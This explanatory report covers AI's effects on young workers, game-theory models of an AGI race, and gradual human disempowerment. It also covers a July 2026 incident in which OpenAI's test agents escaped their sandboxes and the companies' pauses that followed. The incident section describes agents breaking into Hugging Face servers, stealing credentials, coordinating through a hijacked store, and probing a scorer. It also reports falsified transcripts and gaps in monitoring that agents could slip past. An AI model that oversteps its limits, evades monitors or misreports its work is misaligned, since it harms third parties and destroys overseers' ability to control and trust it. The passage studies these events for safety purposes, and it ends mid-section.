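The evidence on young workers is more worrying, but researchers disagree about it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used ADP's payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25. In 2025 they found that these workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, even after accounting for firm-wide changes. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%, though they still saw no widespread displacement. In the OECD survey, among employers who said AI contributed to their staff cuts, 47% said inexperienced workers were hit harder and 9% said experienced workers were. That 47% represents only 1.7% of firms that use AI.

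Other studies find almost no effect from AI. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and Brookings reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than during earlier waves of technology. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official pay records and ruled out an average effect of more than about 2% on earnings or hours. These results may be compatible with the Stanford finding. People in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so a large loss among them would hardly change the national mix, and a study of people who have jobs can miss graduates who were never hired. Factors other than AI, such as the technology industry's hiring slump after interest rates rose in 2022, could also explain part of the Stanford gap.

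Chen expects displacement to appear first as jobs that companies never create, which are harder to detect than layoffs. Laid-off workers who file for unemployment benefits appear in the weekly claims figures, but graduates who can't find a first job usually don't qualify. A government that watches claims could therefore see the lowest number since 1969 while AI was already keeping graduates out of some professions.

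## Two arguments that the reaction would fail: competition and weakened institutions

Congress could probably end a slump like the one in the Citrini scenario, because sending people money is quick and popular. Making AI less dangerous may be harder. Companies and countries that understand the danger may keep racing anyway, because stopping alone wouldn't make them safer. Governments and markets also serve people partly because they need people, and AI could reduce that need.

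### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. David Tan, a finance researcher, first circulated the model in December 2025. The country that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. If the system is safe, the leader gets most or all of the benefit. If it isn't, both countries suffer the same disaster. Their expected payoffs are

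leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

where *V* is the value of a safe system, *S* the follower's share of it, π the chance that the system is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each country, and *I* the leader's investment.

Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. *D* drops out because the expected harm from the disaster is the same for both countries, so however bad the disaster would be, it gives neither country a reason to let the other go first.

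Suppose the follower gets nothing, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, the investment is 1 and a disaster would cost each country 100. A country would rather lead than follow once *V* exceeds about 1.1, but it expects to gain from deploying only if *V* exceeds about 12.2. Between those values, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries rush to deploy the system even though each expects to lose more than it gains. If a disaster would cost 1,000, the region extends to a *V* of about 112.

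In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack can expect to stay at peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason the country has not to start one. Tan thinks AGI is different because a country that holds back would still suffer if its rival made a mistake.

### What holding back has to achieve

A simpler example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose winning the race is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and each racer has an even chance of winning. Each side would lose 100 in a disaster, which has a 10% chance of happening that neither side can change by acting alone. A country that races expects to gain 5 from the race and lose 10 from the risk of disaster, for a total of −5. A country that holds back gains nothing and still expects to lose 10. Racing is better by 5, and would still be better by 5 if each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster.

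Now suppose that a country can cut the chance of disaster to 5% by holding back, perhaps because its rival no longer has to hurry:

| Cost of disaster | Chance of disaster if one side holds back | Payoff from racing | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | −5 | −10 |
| 1,000 | 10% | −95 | −100 |
| 100 | 5% | −5 | −5 |
| 1,000 | 5% | −95 | −50 |

With the lower chance, the two choices are equally good if a disaster causes a loss of 100, and restraint is better if the loss is larger. In general, restraint is better if the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the loss, exceeds 5. A reduction of one percentage point is enough if the loss is above 500, and less than a thousandth of a percentage point is enough if the loss is a million. Tan's result is therefore least robust for the worst disasters, because it can be reversed even if restraint reduces the risk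 only slightly.

Restraint could plausibly have some effect, because if the leading country slows down, the other has less reason to skip tests. Tan himself assumes that a system becomes safer the longer people work on its safety, but he compares leading and following at the same moment of deployment. This leaves out any extra time both countries gain when one delays deployment.

Restraint can also raise the risk if the rival is more careless. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if a country races and 12% if it holds back while its rival continues. Racing is better by 7 when the harm from a disaster is 100, and by 25 when it is 1,000, so the people who fear a disaster most have the strongest reason to race. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but they can't all be right that they are more careful than the others.

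### What a warning shot changes

Tan concludes that a warning shot alone would not slow the race. It might convince both sides that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of a disaster cancels out of their decision whether to race. If each side also thinks it is the more careful one, a warning shot could make them race faster.

But people would probably learn more from a warning shot about how likely a disaster is than about how bad it would be. The chance that the system is safe, π, does affect whether a country prefers to lead, because a country gains nothing by winning with an unsafe system. This effect is weak if the prize is large. With a prize of 10, an investment of 1 and nothing for the follower, a country prefers to lead as long as it thinks the system has more than a 10% chance of being safe. With a prize of 1.5, it would have to think the chance was above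 about 67%.

Tan also grants that a warning shot would work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable. People who hope for warning shots usually expect this kind of response. Carlsmith, for instance, expected laws and international agreements to follow a serious incident. The model gives good reason to doubt that fear alone would restrain competitors, but it doesn't estimate how likely governments are to pass such laws.

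The evidence that real developers behave like the racers in the model is thin. Tan mentions that OpenAI dissolved a safety team in 2024, and that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. But leaders who didn't believe the warnings would have acted the same way. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that a company will accept at least a short delay without waiting for its rivals.

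### When both sides would rather stop

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who say "if we don't build it, they will" are treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

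The example above can become either one. Suppose two countries agree to develop AGI slowly and share the prize equally, which cuts the chance of disaster to 2%. If both keep the agreement, each expects 5 − 2 = 3. If one secretly races while the other complies, it is sure to win the whole prize but brings back the 10% risk. One country's payoffs are then as follows, if a disaster costs 100:

| What the country does | Its rival keeps the agreement | Its rival races |
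|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agreement | 3 | −10 |
| Races | 0 | −5 |

This is a trust dilemma, because each country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. If the harm from a disaster were 50 instead of 100, a country would get 5 by cheating on a compliant rival and 4 by complying, so the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A warning that convinces both countries the harm would be 100 can therefore make an agreement possible.

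Each side's trust in the other also matters. If the disaster's harm is set at 100, a country should keep the agreement when it thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to do the same. If the harm is 1,000, anything above 6.25% is enough. A country that is certain its rival will race still does better by 5 if it races too, as in Tan's model. But a worse disaster gives a country that isn't certain a strong reason to risk restraint.

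Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan answers that their model begins before the race, while in his the race is under way and each side assumes the other will speed up. If he is right, an agreement has the best chance before either side is close to deploying.

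Other researchers also think that selfish governments could choose restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation may become possible once a model includes risks such as misuse and misalignment. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung, 2025) questions how much winning is worth, since the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the loser. If winning were worth only 2 in the original example, racing would be better by just 1 before counting the risk of disaster. With disaster counted as a loss of 100, restraint would then be the better choice if it cut the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point.

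### Deposits, shared prizes and inspections

Tan proposes that a regulator require developers to deposit money before they deploy AGI, and keep the deposit of anyone who deploys without an independent safety certificate. The regulator has to take the money beforehand because nobody could collect it after a disaster that killed everyone. In the original example, a deposit of 10 would remove the advantage of racing, since the winner would lose as much as it gained.

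Tan calculates that the leader would be as cautious as is best for both countries together if its liability were twice the cost of the disaster to each. He admits that nobody could deposit that much. Smaller deposits would still help, as might insurance if insurers charged careless developers more. But a developer that expects to dominate the world may think the money well spent. A government can demand deposits only from companies under its control, and nobody could impose them on the United States and China unless both agreed.

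Countries would fear losing less if the winner shared the prize. If the loser received half, neither side would gain anything by being first. With a 90% chance of safety, an investment of 1 and a loss of 100 from a disaster, giving the loser about 48% would be enough to make the countries wait as long as is best for both. But the winner in Tan's model gains complete power over the loser, so it could keep the whole prize. A promise to share is more credible if the winner's advantage is smaller, as Dung expects, but then the countries also have less reason to race.

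Inspections could help if the leading country learned from them that its rival is far behind and that it has time for safety work. But near the end of the race, the lagging country could learn from them that it is about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

### Why governments and employers need people

In the race model, each government treats harm to its country as a loss. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether governments would keep caring about citizens whom AI could replace. In their account, people gradually lose influence as AI takes over their roles in companies, governments and culture, until they can no longer regain it. The account doesn't assume that AI systems seek power or deceive anyone.

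People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may give people more influence, though it is less visible. Companies, governments and armies can't function without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilisation serves human interests mostly because it needs people in this way.

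Companies need people to make things and to buy them, which gives people influence over them. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a five-month strike in 2023, when the studios still needed them to write. If AI did most of the work, strikes would disrupt little, and without some new source of income people would have less money to reward or punish companies with.

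Taxes give a government a similar reason to look after its people. Suppose it collects 80 of every 100 dollars of revenue from wages and 20 from AI profits. A policy that lowers wages by 10% and raises AI profits by 10% would lose it $8 from wages and gain it $2 from AI profits, a net loss of $6. If the shares were reversed, the same policy would gain it $6. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and often give them less say.

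Governments also need people's consent, since even a dictator relies on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could watch the population, predict protests and operate weapons without the risk of refusal. It could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what those laws meant.

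If this is right, people would lose the means to correct the problem as the need to correct it grew, and early signs might be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers in that model have the most leverage while wages are still rising, when they have the least reason to use it.

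### Remedies that create new dependence

Institutions can normally restrain one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between institutions can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. AI companies could do the same, and would gain more influence as their wealth grew.

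Some remedies would also replace one problem with another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and send everyone money. That would keep people fed and prevent a slump in demand, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their work or taxes. Without jobs, they could not put pressure on it by threatening to strike.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring people to make critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of property, and giving people AI representatives that defend their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to evade a rule the more money it costs them. International competition adds to the pressure against such limits. If one country protected human jobs and grew by 3% a year while another replaced its workers and grew by 8%,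 the second economy would grow about 60% relative to the first in ten years. Whether governments would accept falling behind depends on how much they fear their rivals, as in the race for AGI.

### Property, votes and the power of kings

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, replied in 2025 with *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He pointed out that people can own things even if nobody will hire them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn money, governments can take more than half of it in taxes and give that to people.

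Other critics make a similar point about retirees, who live on savings and pensions even though employers no longer need them. The comparison shows that people can be comfortable without working, but retirees also vote in large numbers and have strong allies in workers, most of whom expect to retire one day and want the system to last.

Davidson concedes that most people own little capital, so power could end up with a small group of owners, executives and officials. But he doubts that this group would lose its power too. He argues that there are few leading companies and countries, that their leaders would have honest AI advisers if developers had solved alignment, and that these leaders would have strong reason to stop competing before competition ruined them. He guesses that if AI is well aligned, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among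 people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it offers much less reassurance that society would correct a danger. The remaining leaders would protect themselves but have little reason to prevent harm to everyone else, and the public could no longer force them to.

Defenders of the paper reply that property is worth only as much as the government's willingness to enforce it, and that people who lose their savings can't earn more if their labour is worthless. They also doubt that people with formal power will keep real control, since British officials still collect taxes in the king's name although he has no say in how they spend the money. One critic answered that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled after an invasion. This history suggests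 that people with formal power would notice a threat and fight back, although these kings lost.

Votes could protect ordinary people better than property, because nearly every adult has a vote. In the midterm elections of November 2026, American politicians still depended on voters whose work paid for most of the federal budget. Voters could use that influence to set rules before they lose it. Norway is an encouraging example because it was a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and still is one. But Norway taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run the country, so it doesn't show how a democracy would fare if its government needed hardly anyone.

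Davidson is also less worried than Kulveit and colleagues about politicians who follow AI advice. He thinks an AI that is competent and faithful to people's interests could govern better than politicians do, and that everyone could have an AI to represent them in politics. Much of the disagreement is about whom such systems would serve. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry may help it get its way against the minister and the voters.

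A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that several features of today's world make total disempowerment unlikely, but that each would be hard to restore once lost. One defender of the argument expects AI's legal status to change first. If AI systems gained rights and could own property, Davidson's claim that capital income goes to people would no longer hold.

### Would people give up their power without a fight?

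Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. He thinks they treat people as onlookers, even though new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to take different paths because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

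Jedlička is right that the paper says too little about conflict, but it does address opposition. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the problem and stop it, and argue that people's means of doing so would weaken. The Luddites fit that argument fairly well. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and the machines stayed in use. A government with automated police would not have to worry about whether its forces sympathised with the rioters.

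Conflict may not reduce the danger either. Jedlička imagines "AI loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, fighting groups that have lost their jobs to it. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology itself does. The result might be strict limits on AI, or a government that builds more of it to keep order.

Davidson's most practical objection is that a gradual change leaves time to respond. He argues that people will understand the problem better once it has begun and may have powerful AI to help them solve it, so he suggests leaving most of the work until later. That is reasonable if people still have enough influence when the problem becomes clear. But if wages rise until shortly before they collapse, waiting for clear evidence could mean missing the years when workers and taxpayers had the most influence.

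## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the AI companies' response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI paused part of its training twice in the next ten weeks, although Tan's race model implies that competitors will carry on after such a warning. Both pauses were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end them.

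### How a test turned into an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI had set up to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI said in a technical report on 26 August that it had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

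Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The agents kept trying and began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

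The attack did not even help the agents get higher scores by cheating. Most of them already had the correct answers, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer never made that check. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions.

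Over three days, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected passwords and similar credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because the attack would do unauthorised harm, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

### Two months of missed signs

OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the software store to get onto the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams saw some of this activity. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

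A week later, the agents overloaded the store and it crashed. Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. The staff closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents got back onto the internet the next day.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, after an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the experimental model.

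The response lag was 55 days, counted from 26 May. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 37% in that time, so AI progress during the delay made little difference. The agents' speed mattered far more, because they took only three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI already had software that searched its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The stuck valve at the Davis-Besse reactor is a close parallel, because in both cases people had seen the fault in a fairly harmless form, but those who needed the warning never received it.

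### How much outsiders could check

Most of this history comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that were often unreliable. They disclosed that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

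On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that American officials have after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR has also asked for deeper access, so that outsiders can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a company's remedy addresses the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

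OpenAI called the attack the product of a rare combination of circumstances, but too many other cases of AI misbehaviour have since been reported for it to be a freak event. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions misbehaviour by Google's AI as well. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of these cases may have been minor.

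### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research systems. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models attempt tasks and receive rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August. The company kept its largest planned run on hold longer, restarting it on 28 August, 39 days after linking its agents to the attack.

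The attack was one of two reasons OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's safety rules require stronger safeguards for a model at that level even before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the delay might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing down one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

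Smaller training runs, other research and product development continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of its size. The new monitoring is a more lasting expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

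In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its earliest known break-ins dated from April, and it did not disclose them until more than three months later.

By then, people who wanted slower development had begun to speak of "pacing the frontier", and an open letter used the phrase as its title. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg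 suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Evaluators can tell a company that it is going too fast, but having them there doesn't slow it down. The parts of Amodei's plan that would slow it down need rivals or governments to agree, and he got praise for those parts but no binding agreement.

Eight days after the essay, OpenAI had another escape. An agent in training, which should have had no internet access, used a configuration error to contact another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models. It reacted within days of the first sign, compared with almost eight weeks in the summer. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed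 on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

| Measure | What prompted it | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's longer hold | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | Its largest planned training run | Smaller training runs under stricter rules | Restarted on 28 August |
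| Anthropic's pause | Safety and security concerns after its own incidents | External cybersecurity evaluations, riskier training environments | Other development and releases | Lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI's second pause | An agent's internet access on 20 September | Training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal safety tests | The release planned for October | Other releases | Still on hold on 18 November |

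The last measure in the table involved giving up a product. In late September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

### A promise withdrawn in February

In February 2026, six months before these pauses, Anthropic had removed a firmer commitment from its safety policy. It had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the reasoning Tan describes, that if a company stops, a more reckless rival takes the lead.

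Even after the change, Anthropic paused some of its work in August. But the old commitment gave outsiders a standard for judging whether Anthropic should stop. Without it, they can only check whether the company has met conditions that it set for itself and can change.

A company can also fail to recognise that it has reached its own warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic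 acceleration". Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found. If specialists with months of access were surprised, a company relying on its own judgment could easily miss that it had reached a warning level.

### The models released between the pauses

The companies kept releasing models throughout this period. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its pause, and Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses.

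Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had confirmed that the model met the critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI released it because it judged the safeguards sufficient, and it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Its evidence looked good. In simulations of the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol.

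Both results come from OpenAI's own tests. The company built the first test around the behaviour it had just seen in July, and a model can improve on a familiar test without becoming safer in general. Carlsmith warned about remedies that hide a fault in this way. Astra's good results also did not carry over to its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as that model's failures a few weeks later show.

The releases continued in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, and Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after its previous leading model, according to thezvi's *AI #192*. Carbon ranked first on a widely used index of AI ability, though the public could not use it yet.

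### How far the correction got

Noticing the danger was the weakest step. The public learned of the attack because its victim disclosed it. The investigation was also easier than future ones may be, because the agents described their attempts at deception in their written reasoning. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

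Monitoring has improved since July, but outsiders have found gaps in it. In a trial earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research looked for ways around OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they estimated that only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. They also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

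Once investigators compared their findings, they could easily attribute the attack to AI, because the credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected matched those stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI also accepted that the danger was worth acting on, and called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

Finding a measure that works has been harder. The September escape came after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that during the second pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. OpenAI then decided to train its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages, without any live internet access. This is a stronger remedy than fixing flaws one at a time, because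 an agent has to get through several barriers before it can reach anyone outside. OpenAI plans to restore access when its safeguards justify it, but Engadget notes that it hasn't explained what safeguards would be enough.

OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Soares and Yudkowsky predicted that companies would respond to an AI disaster by arguing for more AI as a defence. OpenAI's response only partly fits this prediction, since the company also slowed down, and AI agents did find flaws that people had overlooked. But relying on AI to defend against AI gives a company another reason to keep building capable models.

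All these measures deal with agents that escape from tests and training, but do little about the use of AI to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, METR thinks this use probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Similarly, the reaction to Three Mile Island made reactors safer but did not address the larger harm from coal. A company could prevent every escape like July's and still build a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

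### Did the warning work?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the first pause as a good sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that to pace the frontier, companies need to give themselves enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, whether they choose to or have to. In her view, this doesn't require a delay of any fixed length.

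OpenAI's response to the attack is good evidence that AI developers will sometimes act before a disaster. Nobody died, yet OpenAI delayed its largest training run, let outside researchers in and published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes. It reacted faster to the second escape than to the first. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage of development. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

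The case against is that OpenAI itself chose what to stop, set the conditions for starting again and judged whether it had met them. Training had been running for three weeks by the time the public learned that the second pause was over, and nobody outside the company had the authority to extend the pause. Axios pointed out that nothing ensures OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time, and that market pressure will affect how long they hold back. OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff by August, and in October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had dismissed three safety researchers.

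The pauses also put the companies only slightly behind in the race. If task length doubles every four months, a company that stops completely falls about 6% behind a rival after 11 days, 8% after two weeks and 25% after 39 days. OpenAI never stopped completely, so it probably lost less. Even a company that cares mostly about winning can accept delays this small, and caution also protects it from lawsuits, regulation and another embarrassing break-in. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if safety required a six-month pause.

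The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to such a test. By mid-November, OpenAI had held the model back for at least seven weeks, during which Google announced a model that took first place. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in response, though it had Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra to offer customers in the meantime.

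## The share sell-off of September 2026: what markets reward and penalise

Investors influence how fast AI develops because they decide what AI companies are worth and how cheaply those companies can raise money. In September 2026, on the first Monday after Dario Amodei and other AI executives called for slower development, investors sold shares in the companies that make AI chips and bought shares in some of the companies that buy those chips.

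### Sellers and buyers of chips

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 5.9% on 14 September, its largest one-day drop since 1 July. All 30 chip companies in the index lost value, according to the Chinese market report *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (金融界, 2026). Nvidia fell 3.4% and the chip designer Arm almost 10%. The Dutch machine maker ASML fell 6% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13%, according to *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026).

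Shares in some of the biggest chip buyers rose. In morning trading, Alphabet gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, although Amazon fell 1.6% (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). By the close, the S&P 500 had lost only 0.5%, and the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta had gained 2.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Two large cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, rose more than 13%.

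Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg why a slowdown would divide the industry this way. Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' spending, whereas Microsoft or Google can stop building data centres if AI stops improving quickly and keep earning money from the ones they have. For example, a company that earns $150 billion a year before investment and spends $100 billion of it on data centres has $50 billion left. If it halves that spending and slower growth cuts its earnings by $10 billion, it has $90 billion left.

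Other news also hurt shares that day. Oil prices rose, and the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. Expensive borrowing hurts anyone who builds data centres. But neither oil nor interest rates can easily explain why Nvidia fell while Meta rose, so the call for a slowdown was probably the main reason for the difference.

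Investors were still far from convinced that a slowdown would happen. If they thought a real slowdown would cut the value of chip companies by 40%, a 5.9% fall means they raised its probability by about 15 percentage points, or less if interest rates caused part of the fall. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown would happen, because no company had announced a moratorium on training.

### The rebound, and the attack that moved nothing

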